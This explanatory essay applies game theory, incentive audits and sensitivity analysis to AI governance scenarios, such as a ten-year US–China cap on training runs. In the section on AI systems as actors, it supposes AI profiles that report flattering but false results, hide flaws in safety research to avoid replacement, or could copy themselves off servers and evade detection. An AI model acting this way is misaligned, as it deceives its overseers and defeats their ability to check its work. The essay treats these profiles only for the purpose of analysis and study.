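# Testing whether the actors in an AI scenario would behave as written: incentive audits, wargames and simulations

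## What it means for a depicted future to be stable

A scenario about advanced AI describes a possible future, including which systems companies build, how governments respond, and what the systems then do. Some authors offer their scenarios as forecasts, others as recommendations. The actors in a scenario are those whose choices the story depends on, which may be states, firms, factions within either, or AI systems. A depicted future is stable if no actor in it would do better, by its own standards, by acting differently from how the author wrote it.

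Suppose an author writes a scenario in which two states lead the world in AI. Both fear that a race will push them into building systems they cannot control, so they agree to cap the size of training runs, the large computations that produce new models. Both keep to the cap for ten years, by which time safety research has caught up. Real proposals are similar. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that Washington and Beijing lead a group of countries that would limit the size of training runs. Verification is a key part of their proposed agreement because the parties do not trust each other. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice* explains that such a deal is attractive because each country can take its time over safety without worrying about the other "cutting corners and racing ahead". But a state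 that secretly exceeds the cap while its rival complies stands to gain the lead that the rival signed the agreement to prevent.

### Best responses and equilibrium

The table below sets this out in the standard form used in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Each state can either keep the cap or cheat in secret, which makes four possible results. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's. A higher number means a result that the state prefers.

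| | State B keeps the cap | State B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State A cheats** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. An actor's best response is the option that serves it best, given what the others do and what it knows. If B keeps the cap, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by keeping the cap and 2 by cheating. Cheating is therefore A's best response whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The author intended both states to be in the top-left cell, but each has a profitable deviation, which is a departure from the script that leaves the actor better off. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one for each actor, from which no single actor has a profitable deviation. The only equilibrium here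 is mutual cheating, though both states prefer mutual restraint.

Talking beforehand does not help, because neither state can enforce the other's promise. Game theorists call such promises "cheap talk". Letting B see what A does before B chooses does not help either, because B would still gain by cheating if A kept the cap, and A can foresee this.

Making the two governments less selfish would not necessarily remove the dilemma, because payoffs stand for everything an actor cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that entirely unselfish people can face the same dilemma, using the example of two saints who are each devoted to the hungry children of a different city. Two governments that cared only about safety could face it too, if each trusted its own laboratories more than the other's. An author may write that both leaders have come to value the agreement for its own sake,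 but that is a claim about payoffs and needs evidence like any other.

The more usual remedy is to change the game. Suppose that inspectors have a three-in-four chance of catching a cheat before the cheating has paid off, and that the other state then abandons the cap too, leaving both in an open race with a payoff of 2 each. (The payoffs now have to be treated as amounts, whereas before only their order mattered.) Cheating on a state that keeps the cap is then worth ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 2 = 2.5 on average, compared with 3 for keeping it. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 4 − 2*p*, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium once *p* reaches one half.

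Mutual cheating also remains an equilibrium. A state that keeps the cap while its rival cheats can expect ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 0 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would get by cheating too. Which outcome occurs depends on what each state expects of the other. When the economist Karl-Göran Mäler presented the 1994 prize in economics to Nash and two others, he said in *Award ceremony speech* that a Nash equilibrium is stable when all players have correct expectations of each other's strategy. An author who has shown that restraint is an equilibrium still needs to explain how two suspicious governments came to expect it.

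### Threats and promises when the moment comes

The inspections work only because B threatens to drop the cap if it catches A cheating. The threat is believable because, after catching A, B would get 0 by keeping the cap and 2 by joining the race.

Other threats fail this check. If the inspectors catch only one cheat in four, the prospect of a renewed race no longer deters anyone, since cheating is worth ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 2 = 3.5. So each state makes a harsher threat, to destroy a cheating partner's data centres, although the partner would then strike back and both would end at −4. If A believes this threat, cheating is worth ¾ × 4 + ¼ × (−4) = 2, so A keeps the cap, and B does too for the same reason. Neither state ever has to carry out its threat, so it loses nothing by making it, and the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium by the definition above. But if B did catch A cheating, B would get −4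 by carrying out the threat and 2 by simply racing, so it would race. A can work this out in advance, so it cheats.

Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 prize, addressed this problem with what he called subgame perfection, which he introduced in 1965, according to Econlib. A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some decision onwards. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the actors never reach. This rules out threats and promises that an actor would have no incentive to keep when the time came. Promises matter as much as threats in AI scenarios. If a state offers to share its technology in year ten in return for its rival's restraint now, it will already have benefited from that restraint by year ten and may have little reason to share. A scenario writer therefore also needs to work out what each actor would do if another broke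 the agreement, even if no one breaks it in the story.

Subgame perfection is a strict standard, and a threat that fails it may still deter, because A cannot be certain that B would stay cool-headed. On the numbers above, if A puts the chance that B would strike anyway at more than one in three, cheating is again worth less than keeping the cap. A state can also remove its own option to back down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how Cortés burned the ships in which his small force had landed in Mexico, so that his soldiers could not retreat and the Aztecs could see that they couldn't. A scenario author who relies on either device has to write it into the scenario, by giving B a reputation for rashness or some mechanism that removes its choice.

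Over ten years, the same two parties face this choice many times. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma, because a party that cheats loses the other's cooperation in later years. A known end date undermines this. In the last year neither state has any later cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Since both expect this, they have no reason to cooperate the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The payoffs may also change over time, so an agreement that was an equilibrium when signed can stop being one years later. A commenter on a scenario announcement by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes AI scenarios, asked how the deal would stay stable once American and Chinese officials both learned of an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman systems in secret.

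### What each party could get without the deal

A state can cheat on an agreement only after signing it, and it will sign only if it expects more from the agreement than from its outside option, which is what it could expect without a deal. In the table, an open race was worth 2 to each state. But if A is well ahead, it may expect 3.5 from the race and B only 1. B will then sign gladly, but A will not give up 3.5 for an agreement worth 3, however good the inspections are.

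The terms can be changed to bring A in, but every concession to one side changes the comparison for the other. Friedman makes this objection to a proposed agreement between the United States and China in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*: access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing but are what Washington is least likely to grant, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The difficulty is real, but acceptable terms may still exist. Whether they do depends on how much both sides gain by avoiding the race, and a danger that threatens both equally widens the range of terms they would accept. Outside options also change after signing, so a state that was behind in year one and has caught up by year five has less reason to stay.

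Even if no signatory would gain by abandoning a deal alone, two signatories might both prefer a different deal that harms everyone left out of it. Nash's definition does not cover this case because it considers only actors who deviate one at a time. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the same US–China proposal, argued that any plan that avoids concentrating power has an alternative that differs only in concentrating power in the hands of those who carry it out, and that they would always do better to choose that alternative. "Always" is too strong, since voters and excluded states can sometimes punish the choice, but checking each signatory's incentives separately would miss the possibility.

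### Objections about likelihood, ability and motive

Readers who find a scenario implausible may mean quite different things. One reader of the ten-year story doubts that two governments willing to sign will be in office at the same time. That doubt is about likelihood, and the record of past treaties might help to settle it. Another doubts that a state could hide a data centre large enough to matter, which is a question about ability for engineers and intelligence analysts. A third doubts that a state in the lead would hold back when it doesn't have to, and only this doubt is about incentives.

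People easily confuse what an actor could do with what it would choose to do, especially when the actor is an AI system. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025), a scenario that follows the arrival of superhuman AI month by month, distinguishes the two at one point. A company's safety team finds that a model might be able to copy itself to other servers and evade detection if it escaped. The scenario adds that the tests establish this capability but leave open whether the model would "want" to use it.

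Ability does affect incentives indirectly, because it determines which options an actor has. If no state can hide a large data centre, secret cheating is no longer an option, and the cap may hold even between governments that would both have liked to break it. A training method that needs less computing power can make secret cheating possible again. Likelihood is more independent of incentives. Every actor in a scenario may be playing its best response, and the scenario may still be improbable because it also needs a particular election result or a scientific breakthrough in a particular year.

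### Forecasts and recommendations

What counts as a failure depends on what the scenario claims. *AI 2027* is a forecast that states its goal as predictive accuracy and does not endorse many of the choices made in either of its two endings. Real governments and companies make mistakes, so a good forecast will include some. When the fictional company in *AI 2027* leaves its cybersecurity to a model that is working against it, the scenario remarks that the company has placed "substantial trust in an untrustworthy AI". A critic who says the company should have acted otherwise therefore agrees with *AI 2027*. To show a failure, the critic would have to show that the company, with the aims and information it has in the story, would have seen the better option and taken it.

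This is why the author has to mark the mistakes. If an actor passes over a profitable deviation without comment, a reader cannot tell whether the mistake is the actor's or the author's. It also helps to explain why the actor makes the mistake. In *AI 2027*, the evidence against the model is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. If the company believes both, continuing may even be its best response.

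Another reason to allow forecasts some latitude is that people often need practice to reach an equilibrium, the point where behaviour settles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that subjects in laboratory versions of a one-off prisoner's dilemma tend to cooperate at first and learn to defect after some number of rounds. Governments facing superhuman AI for the first time will not have had that kind of practice.

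A recommendation has no such latitude, and the same finding counts against it because ten years is long enough to learn to defect. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". It describes the US–China agreement to which Friedman objected. Anyone who recommends an agreement between two states must assume that both will read the terms closely and keep looking for an advantage as long as it lasts, so the agreement cannot depend on one of them overlooking a loophole. Whoever recommends it need not show that the states will adopt it unprompted, since a recommendation is meant to persuade them, but must show that signing is better for each state than its outside options and that the agreement will hold once signed.

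Many scenarios mix forecasts with recommendations. The AI Futures Project also considers Plan A "plausible enough to aim for", which is a modest prediction, and *Is it Actually a Deal?* complains that it is unclear which parts of the scenario are predictions and which are hopes. The complaint is fair wherever an international body in a story keeps making wise decisions. A forecast of such decisions needs a reason to expect the body's members to be wise, while a recommendation needs rules that would lead members who are not especially wise to decide the same way.

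### Three kinds of test

Any test of incentives depends on assumptions about what each actor wants, can do and knows. Game theorists who study real situations often get one of these wrong, so a deviation found in a test may be a flaw in the scenario or an error in the tester's picture of the actor. An incentive audit checks each actor's decisions on paper and can reveal profitable deviations that a careful reader could have found in the text. A wargame puts people in the actors' places, has them live with the simulated consequences, and can reveal moves that the scenario's author never thought of. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) argues that a single expert finds it too hard to think through how several actors with divergent goals will interact, which is part of the reason wargames can reveal such moves. In a simulation, software makes the decisions,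 using either simple programmed rules or language models. Researchers can run it many times with altered assumptions to find out which ones the outcome depends on.

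## Auditing each actor's incentives on paper

An incentive audit needs only the text of a scenario and some knowledge of its actors. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that scenario writers ask themselves, "Is the world in equilibrium?" The post explains that many policy proposals depend on some actor failing to follow its incentives for no apparent reason. An auditor looks for such failures in five steps:

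1. List the actors.
2. Find the decisions on which the outcome turns.
3. For each decision, write down the scripted action, the alternatives, what the actor knows and what it wants. Choose the alternative that would serve the actor best, then write down who would notice it and what they would do.
4. Mark the scripted action as best, close or dominated.
5. Name the assumption on which that verdict depends.

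"Best" means that the auditor found no alternative that serves the actor better. "Close" means that a modest change in the assumptions would reverse the ranking. "Dominated" means that some alternative clearly serves the actor better, given what the author has the others do. (Game theorists use the word more strictly, for an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do.)

The two states with a ten-year cap on training runs can serve as an example, with some detail added. State A is home to the leading firm, and State B is about a year behind. Both states declare their large data centres, a joint inspectorate visits them, and either state may leave the agreement if the inspectors report a breach by the other. The firm holds a licence from State A and must report every large training run. Its most capable AI system, trained before the cap took effect, does much of the safety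 research and screens the firm's computer logs for the inspectors. In the author's story, the firm reports all its runs and the AI system does its work honestly.

### Choosing the actors and the decisions

The story names the first actors to list, which are two states, a firm and an AI system. But a state has a leader, security agencies and usually a legislature, and a firm has a chief executive, a board, investors and staff. Giving every part its own row would produce more rows than anyone could fill in carefully, so an actor is worth splitting only if its parts want different things and one part can act, or block action, without the rest. The firm's staff meet this test, because an engineer who knows of a hidden training run can report it against the chief executive's wishes. Its investors may not, if they can only urge the chief executive to do what he or she already wants. State B's security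 service should have its own row if it could start a covert project and tell the leadership afterwards.

An auditor may also need to treat a state's successive governments as separate actors. Perry and colleagues (2019), quoted in the LessWrong post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, urged researchers to consider how interest groups would react to a policy and what would happen if a new administration reversed course. A ten-year agreement would outlast several governments in a country with regular elections, so the auditor needs to ask whether a successor who gets no credit for signing it would still want to keep it.

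Authors also leave actors out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project post suggested questions that help to find them, including who can override whom and which actors the author assumes will comply without enforcement. In the example, the author never mentions a third country that has large data centres and has not joined the agreement. It belongs in the audit because it could change the ending by renting computing power to State B at sites that the inspectors have no right to enter. Since the author doesn't say what this country does, a sensible starting assumption is that it will keep renting to whoever pays, as it does now.

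An auditor can find the decisions that matter by starting from the ending and working backwards, asking who could have prevented each event. A decision needs no row if the ending would be the same whatever the actor chose. Threatened responses to a breach do need rows, even though nobody breaches the cap in the story.

### Filling in the record sheet

An actor that doesn't want to keep an agreement can openly withdraw or secretly cheat, which are the obvious alternatives. It can also delay, comply only in part or demand new terms. These options are easier to overlook, and they often have milder consequences for the actor. The entry for what an actor knows should contain only what it could know at that point in the story. For example, the reader may know that State A is complying when State B doesn't know this, and State B's doubt gives it a reason to cheat.

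An actor's goals are harder to establish. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a guide to analytic methods, warns that foreign actors' intentions are difficult to understand, especially when they conceal them. Public statements help little, because a government will promise to keep an agreement whether or not it intends to. Conduct is better evidence when the actor had to give something up. For example, if State B once accepted inspections that exposed one of its weapons programmes, that is stronger evidence of its intentions than its speeches.

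The same conduct can fit several goals, however. A firm that delays a product over safety concerns may care about safety or may fear a lawsuit, and the difference matters when it considers a breach that no court would hear about. The auditor therefore needs to look for past occasions when the two goals would have led to different choices. These have to come from outside the scenario, because an auditor who infers State B's goals from its actions in the story will always conclude that it is acting in its own interest.

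An alternative that looks attractive may lose its appeal once others respond, so the auditor has to ask who would notice it. The AI Futures Project faced this question while drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause development. The team realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not yet exist, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

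Naming the assumption behind a verdict lets other people dispute it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no conditions, which allow 512 combinations, and discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It ruled out futures in which a US–China race escalates before AI has greatly accelerated AI research, because it thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without such gains. Someone who thinks governments would race for military uses of much weaker systems can reject this assumption about what governments want and put those futures back.

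### An AI system as an actor

Inferring goals from conduct is much less reliable for an AI system. As *AI 2027* explains, a company can write down the goals and principles it wants a model to have and train the model on them, but it can't check whether the training worked. It can only observe the model's behaviour and theorise about what causes it.

Good behaviour during training is weak evidence of an AI's motivations because different motivations would produce it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motivation that would do equally well in training. Fitness-seekers want to keep their influence over how the AI behaves once it is in use, or something closely tied to that influence, such as reward. Schemers want the same influence as a means to some further end. The third family consists of mixtures of other motivations that happen to produce the same behaviour.

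Even people who have studied the question closely can't say which goal to expect an AI to have. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, compares several candidates, including the developer's written specification, reward, and proxies that correlate with reward in training. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, recalled that the team gave the goal in their story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. An audit that considered only that goal would leave out most of the possibilities.

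The auditor therefore has to fill in the AI system's rows several times. Three profiles cover much of the range: a system that obeys its developers, one that pursues its own ends within limits, and one that seeks power. None of them requires a theory of what happens inside the system, because the auditor only needs a description of its behaviour that helps predict its decisions. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* uses "motivation" in this sense. A commenter on that post argues that a fitness-seeker's unwanted preferences are probably more limited in resources and time than a schemer's, and that schemers are far more dangerous. This supports separating the limited profile from the power-seeking one.

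Averaging the verdicts across profiles would be a mistake. If the story holds only when the system is obedient, the author has to argue that training will succeed, or add safeguards that give the other kinds of system a reason to behave the same way.

### The slowdown audited

The table applies the procedure to the example. The AI system's only scripted action is to report honestly what it finds in its research and in the firm's logs. The system has a row for each profile.

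| Actor and scripted action | What it knows and wants | Best alternative | Who would notice, and what they would do | Verdict | Assumption it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A keeps the cap | Knows it is ahead; wants to keep its lead and to avoid losing control of AI | Leave openly and exploit the lead | State B, at once; it would race too | Close | A's leaders fear an open race more than they value their lead |
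| State B keeps the cap | Knows it is behind and can't be sure that A complies; wants to catch up and to avoid losing control of AI | Train in secret in the third country's data centres | Perhaps A's intelligence services; A would leave | Close | A would probably find out before the project paid off |
| State A leaves at the first sign of a breach by B | Knows the evidence may be wrong; wants the safety research to continue | Stay in and ask for another inspection | State B, which might then risk small breaches | Dominated | One ambiguous finding would not convince A that B is racing |
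| The firm reports every large run | Knows its own logs better than any inspector; wants to stay ahead of rivals and keep its licence | Disguise a large run as several small ones | Its staff and the AI system; if they spoke up, A would withdraw the licence | Close | Someone would speak up, and A would act on it |
| The AI system reports honestly (obeys its developers) | Knows what the firm's managers want; wants to follow their instructions | Leave out whatever the managers tell it to | Inspectors, if they read the logs themselves; they would report the firm | Best if the firm is honest, otherwise dominated | The firm chooses to be honest |
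| The AI system reports honestly (own ends within limits) | Knows how the firm grades its work; wants high grades | Report results that the graders will like, true or not | Researchers who repeat the work; they would retrain it | Close | Researchers repeat enough of the work |
| The AI system reports honestly (seeks power) | Knows the research may lead to its replacement; wants lasting influence | Hide flaws in the safety research | Perhaps nobody; the firm would shut it down if it found out | Best at first, dominated later | People come to rely on its work without checking it |

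State A's threat to leave at the first sign of a breach is the weakest part of the story. If State A is certain that State B is cheating, it does better by joining the race, but if it has only ambiguous evidence, it would give up an agreement that may still be working by leaving. State B can predict that State A will hesitate. The author could replace the threat with a milder response that State A would be willing to carry out, such as demanding access to sites that State B has not declared.

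The rows for the AI system show a different weakness. An obedient system is only as honest as the firm that instructs it, so having it screen the firm's logs gives the inspectors no independent check. A power-seeking system might behave well for years, because the cap delays the training of a more capable successor and gives the system time to earn the firm's trust. Its record would look the same as that of an obedient system in an honest firm.

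### How audits go wrong

An auditor who is very worried about losing control of AI may assume that both states' leaders are too, which would make keeping the cap look like the best choice for both. Intelligence analysts call a similar error mirror imaging. Artner, Girven and Bruce's RAND Corporation report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* defines it as the assumption that foreign leaders would behave much as we imagine our own would in similar circumstances.

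One safeguard is to give each side to a different person. MacDonald (2017), in *Red Hat Analysis*, describes a method that grew out of military wargaming, in which one analyst decides how the home government would respond and another decides for the opponent, drawing on knowledge of its culture and past activities. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* describes a similar method for businesses considering a price increase, in which researchers brief people on the job of a corporate buyer and then ask how they would react. But a team able to imitate one adversary may be unable to imitate another, according to *Red Team Methodology*, a guide to testing defences by imitating an attacker. It adds that nobody would notice the shortfall without a written model of the adversary. In an audit, the entries on what each actor knows and wants can serve as that model.

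Auditors can also assume too much rationality. A deviation that takes a specialist three weeks to find may never occur to a cabinet with a weekend to decide. Leaders also act on pride and impulse. One reader of the AI Futures Project post raised this objection, citing Donald Trump's tariffs and arguing that a personal insult from Xi Jinping could shift American AI policy even though the country's incentives had not changed. Someone replied that the world may not be in equilibrium, but defended the question as a sanity check. On this view, it counts against a plan if a major actor must go against its incentives, but the plan's author can respond by explaining why that actor probably will. This seems right, provided that the explanation is about the particular leader and the particular decision, because the general claim that leaders are often irrational would excuse any plot. The assumption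 of rationality may be safer for a very capable AI system, which could find options that a hurried cabinet would miss.

Another mistake is to try one deviation, find that it fails, and conclude that the scripted action is best. If the auditor in the example had considered only an openly oversized training run, which inspectors would spot, the firm would have seemed likely to stay honest. The auditor thinks of disguising the run only when looking for a second deviation. A pre-mortem, in which the auditor supposes that the agreement has collapsed in year six and writes down how it happened, can help find such options. *RT Handbook v6*, a US Army manual for red teams (groups that challenge their own side's plans), lists this technique alongside stakeholder mapping and a check of key assumptions.

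Checking one row at a time also misses deviations that two actors make together. State A has no frontier laboratory of its own, and the firm would lose its licence if State A caught it hiding a run. But State A's security agency could ask the firm for a secret run and promise to protect its licence. The agency would get a more capable system, the firm would extend its lead, and the official who should have punished the breach would be helping to hide it. To catch this, the auditor can go through the actors in pairs and ask what each could offer the other, starting with pairs in which one is supposed to police the other.

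### Whether structured methods improve judgement

Intelligence agencies have used methods like these for years but have rarely tested them. Artner and colleagues found only a few relevant studies, with mixed results. Structured testing of hypotheses markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one controlled experiment but had little effect in another. A 2004 experiment found that a method for comparing rival hypotheses reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional background in intelligence. Appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred. An audit could backfire in the same way if an author does it alone and lists weak alternatives.

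The same report offers some evidence that structured techniques help analysts consider more possibilities, which is much of the purpose of an audit. In a small sample of intelligence publications, those that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes than those that didn't. The comparison did not measure accuracy, and more thorough analysts may simply have been more likely to use the techniques.

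Evidence on imagining another person's point of view is more discouraging. ACCA's *A matter of perspective* reports on 25 experiments in which the psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues asked 2,816 Americans and Israelis to predict other people's thoughts, feelings and preferences. Imagining the other person's perspective never made participants more accurate and seemed to make them less so. Epley explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise* that the exercise can't give people knowledge they lack. An auditor who can question former officials or former company employees should therefore do so before writing down what their old employers want.

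The study closest to an incentive audit is Green and Armstrong's *Role Thinking* (2011), in which people forecast decisions in nine conflicts by thinking through how each party would see the situation. Second-year university students were right 33% of the time, and naval postgraduate students, who were classed as experts, were right 31% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of novices instead acted out the roles together, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

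These results are a good reason not to treat an audit as a forecast of what the actors will do. An auditor's task is easier than those students' in one respect. To show that a scripted action is dominated, the auditor needs to find only one better alternative and does not have to predict which alternative the actor would choose. But the auditor must still judge what the actor wants, and thinking alone may not improve that judgement. A verdict of "best" deserves even less confidence, because it is also wrong if the auditor has missed a better option.

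## Turning a scenario into a game that can be solved

In the audit of the ten-year slowdown, State B's decision to keep the cap was "close", assuming that State A would probably discover a covert project before it succeeded. A formal game can show how good State A's intelligence would have to be for State B to keep the cap, which a written audit can't, because the game replaces words such as "probably" with numbers whose consequences anyone can work out. However, the author has to leave out much of the story to turn it into a game.

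### From prose to a game tree

Game theorists usually draw a sequence of decisions as a tree, called an extensive-form game. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) describes the tree's parts. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is a move, and each end point lists what every player gets. Points that a player cannot tell apart when it has to move form an information set.

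An author first has to choose the players. The slowdown has at least six actors, counting the third country and State B's security service. If each made one decision with three options, the game tree would have 729 end points. Most authors would keep only the two states as players and treat the other actors as background conditions, so that the third country's willingness to rent out computing power becomes part of State B's chance of success. The game then can't show what the other actors might do on their own initiative, such as the firm and State A's security agency agreeing to hide a training run.

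The next step is to set the order of moves. State B decides whether to start a covert project, chance determines whether anyone finds it, and State A responds. This reduces ten years of decisions to a single decision. It also leaves out delays and small overruns, unless the author adds branches for them.

Information sets keep the players from knowing what only the reader knows. When State A decides whether to stay in the agreement, "State B is complying" and "State B is cheating undetected" belong to the same information set, so State A has to make the same choice in both cases. A simple tree leaves out the ambiguity of real evidence, since the inspectors either find a project or they don't. In the audit, State A's threat to leave was weak because its evidence might be ambiguous. To keep that weakness in the game, the author has to add false alarms as another chance move.

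In some games, payoffs need only rank the outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the case for racing as a payoff matrix in order to dispute it, and warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave his players only a ranking, so that the results would not depend on an arbitrary scale. A ranking is not enough when a state must weigh a gamble, such as breaking an agreement, because the state needs to know how much better success would be than keeping the agreement. Giving each state a single payoff per outcome also hides disagreement within the state. A president who fears losing control of AI and a general who fears losing the race are treated as one decision-maker with an average opinion.

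The last step is to find the game's equilibria, either with software or by working backwards from the end points by hand. If the game has several equilibria, which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other.

### The slowdown in numbers

Suppose State B values continued compliance by both sides at 60, a successful covert project at 100 and a collapse into an open race at 20. Running a covert project lowers State B's payoff by 5 whether or not the project works. All four numbers are invented. Let *d* be the chance that State A detects the project in time, and let *s* be the chance that an undetected project succeeds. Detection leads to the open race. If an undetected project fails, the agreement survives and State B gets 55.

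An undetected project is therefore worth 100*s* + 60(1 − *s*), or 60 + 40*s*, before the cost. Allowing for detection, cheating is worth

(1 − *d*)(60 + 40*s*) + 20*d* − 5.

Setting this equal to 60, the value of complying, gives the break-even detection rate:

*d*\* = (40*s* − 5) / (40 + 40*s*).

The top of the fraction is State B's expected gain from a project certain to stay hidden. The bottom is what State B would lose if the project were detected, which is the 40 points by which the agreement beats a race plus the project's chance of earning another 40.

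| Chance that an undetected project succeeds | Detection rate above which complying is better |
|---|---|
| 10% | Cheating never pays |
| 12.5% | 0% |
| 30% | 13% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 100% | 44% |

Inspectors can deter covert projects even if they miss most of them, because with these numbers State B would lose as much from a collapse as it would gain from success.

Suppose the author believes covert projects hardly ever work and sets *s* at 0.1. With a detection rate of 20%, cheating is worth about 50 and the author concludes that State B will comply. But State B's own engineers have told its leaders that the project has an even chance. By their estimate cheating is worth 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 − 5 = 63, so State B defects. Even if the author is right about how hard the project would be, State B acts on its own beliefs, so the author needs to ask what the people who would run the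 project would tell their leaders. Those people may well be optimistic. The same applies to detection. A surveillance method that State A keeps secret won't deter State B from cheating, even though it may detect the cheating.

### What to do about invented payoffs

Nobody knows what a covert project would be worth to a state, so the payoffs are guesses, and the result can depend on who chose them. The best way to address this is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes the numbers and records when the verdict changes. Suppose that *s* is 0.5 and that better inspections have raised *d* to 0.3. Cheating is now worth 57, which is 3 less than complying, so State B complies. The table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others held fixed, before cheating became the better choice.

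| Number | Starting value | Value at which the verdict flips | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 30% | 25% | −17% |
| Chance that an undetected project succeeds | 50% | 61% | +21% |
| Gain from success, compared with complying | 40 | 48.6 | +21% |
| Loss from collapse, compared with complying | 40 | 30 | −25% |
| Cost of the project | 5 | 2 | −60% |

The project's cost hardly matters, so people who disagree about it don't need to settle it. The other numbers are all fairly close to their tipping points, but some are more uncertain than others. If informed people put the chance of success anywhere between 10% and 90% but agree on the detection rate to within a few percentage points, the story depends mainly on the chance of success. A critic who objects that the numbers are made up can then ask engineers how likely a hidden project of a given size is to succeed.

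Changing one number at a time can make a result look more robust than it is. A success rate of 55% and a detection rate of 27% together flip the result, though neither would alone. Varying the numbers also cannot reveal an option or an actor that the author left out, so the game still depends on the earlier audit.

### Suspicion, repetition and punishment

So far State B has assumed that State A is complying, but it might instead suspect State A of running its own covert project, with the same 50% chance of success and 30% chance of detection. The game then needs two more invented payoffs. If State A's project succeeds in secret, State B gets −60, because it faces a rival with a decisive lead. If both states cheat, the agreement collapses and each gets 20 − 5 = 15.

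A state that complies while its rival cheats can expect 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 60) = 6. Cheating in return yields 15, so mutual cheating is again an equilibrium, alongside mutual restraint. State B would switch from restraint to cheating once it put the chance that State A was cheating above one in four, even if State A had kept the cap all along.

Better inspections also reduce this danger. If the detection rate rises to 40%, State B keeps the cap unless it thinks the chance that State A is cheating is above 56%. At detection rates above 75%, the racing equilibrium disappears. A rate of 25% was enough to deter a state that trusts its rival, so an author who wants an agreement to survive mutual suspicion has to assume much better inspections than one who only needs to deter cheating between states that trust each other.

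Punishment lowers the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If a detected cheat also faced sanctions worth 20 points, the break-even rate at *s* = 0.5 would fall from 25% to 19%. This assumes that State A would impose the sanctions even though they might hurt its own firms.

The prospect of losing later cooperation has a similar effect. If the agreement would otherwise run for a second period on the same terms, and success brings its 40 points only once, the break-even rate falls to 15%. If the lead lasts into the second period and brings another 40, the break-even rate rises to 29%, because the prize doubles while the points spent on the project stay at 5. When the prize is a lasting lead in AI, a long future therefore also makes cheating more attractive, though authors often count on an agreement's long life to hold it together.

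### Models of races without an agreement

An older group of models deals mainly with the value of an open race, which the slowdown example fixed at 20. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

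Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it accepts a higher risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it wins. These effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous, while a wider spread of capability makes it safer because giving up safety is then less likely to change who wins.

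In many cases, the risk of disaster rises when teams know more. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero when the teams know nothing, 33% when each knows its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Halving the enmity lowers the last two figures to 19% and 23%. When both enmity and the spread of capability are low, public information can be safer than private information.

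In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck through a number they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and about 65% of the time when it is 6. They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, the benefit of learning that a rival's score is too far from one's own for racing to be worthwhile outweighs the danger of learning that it is close.

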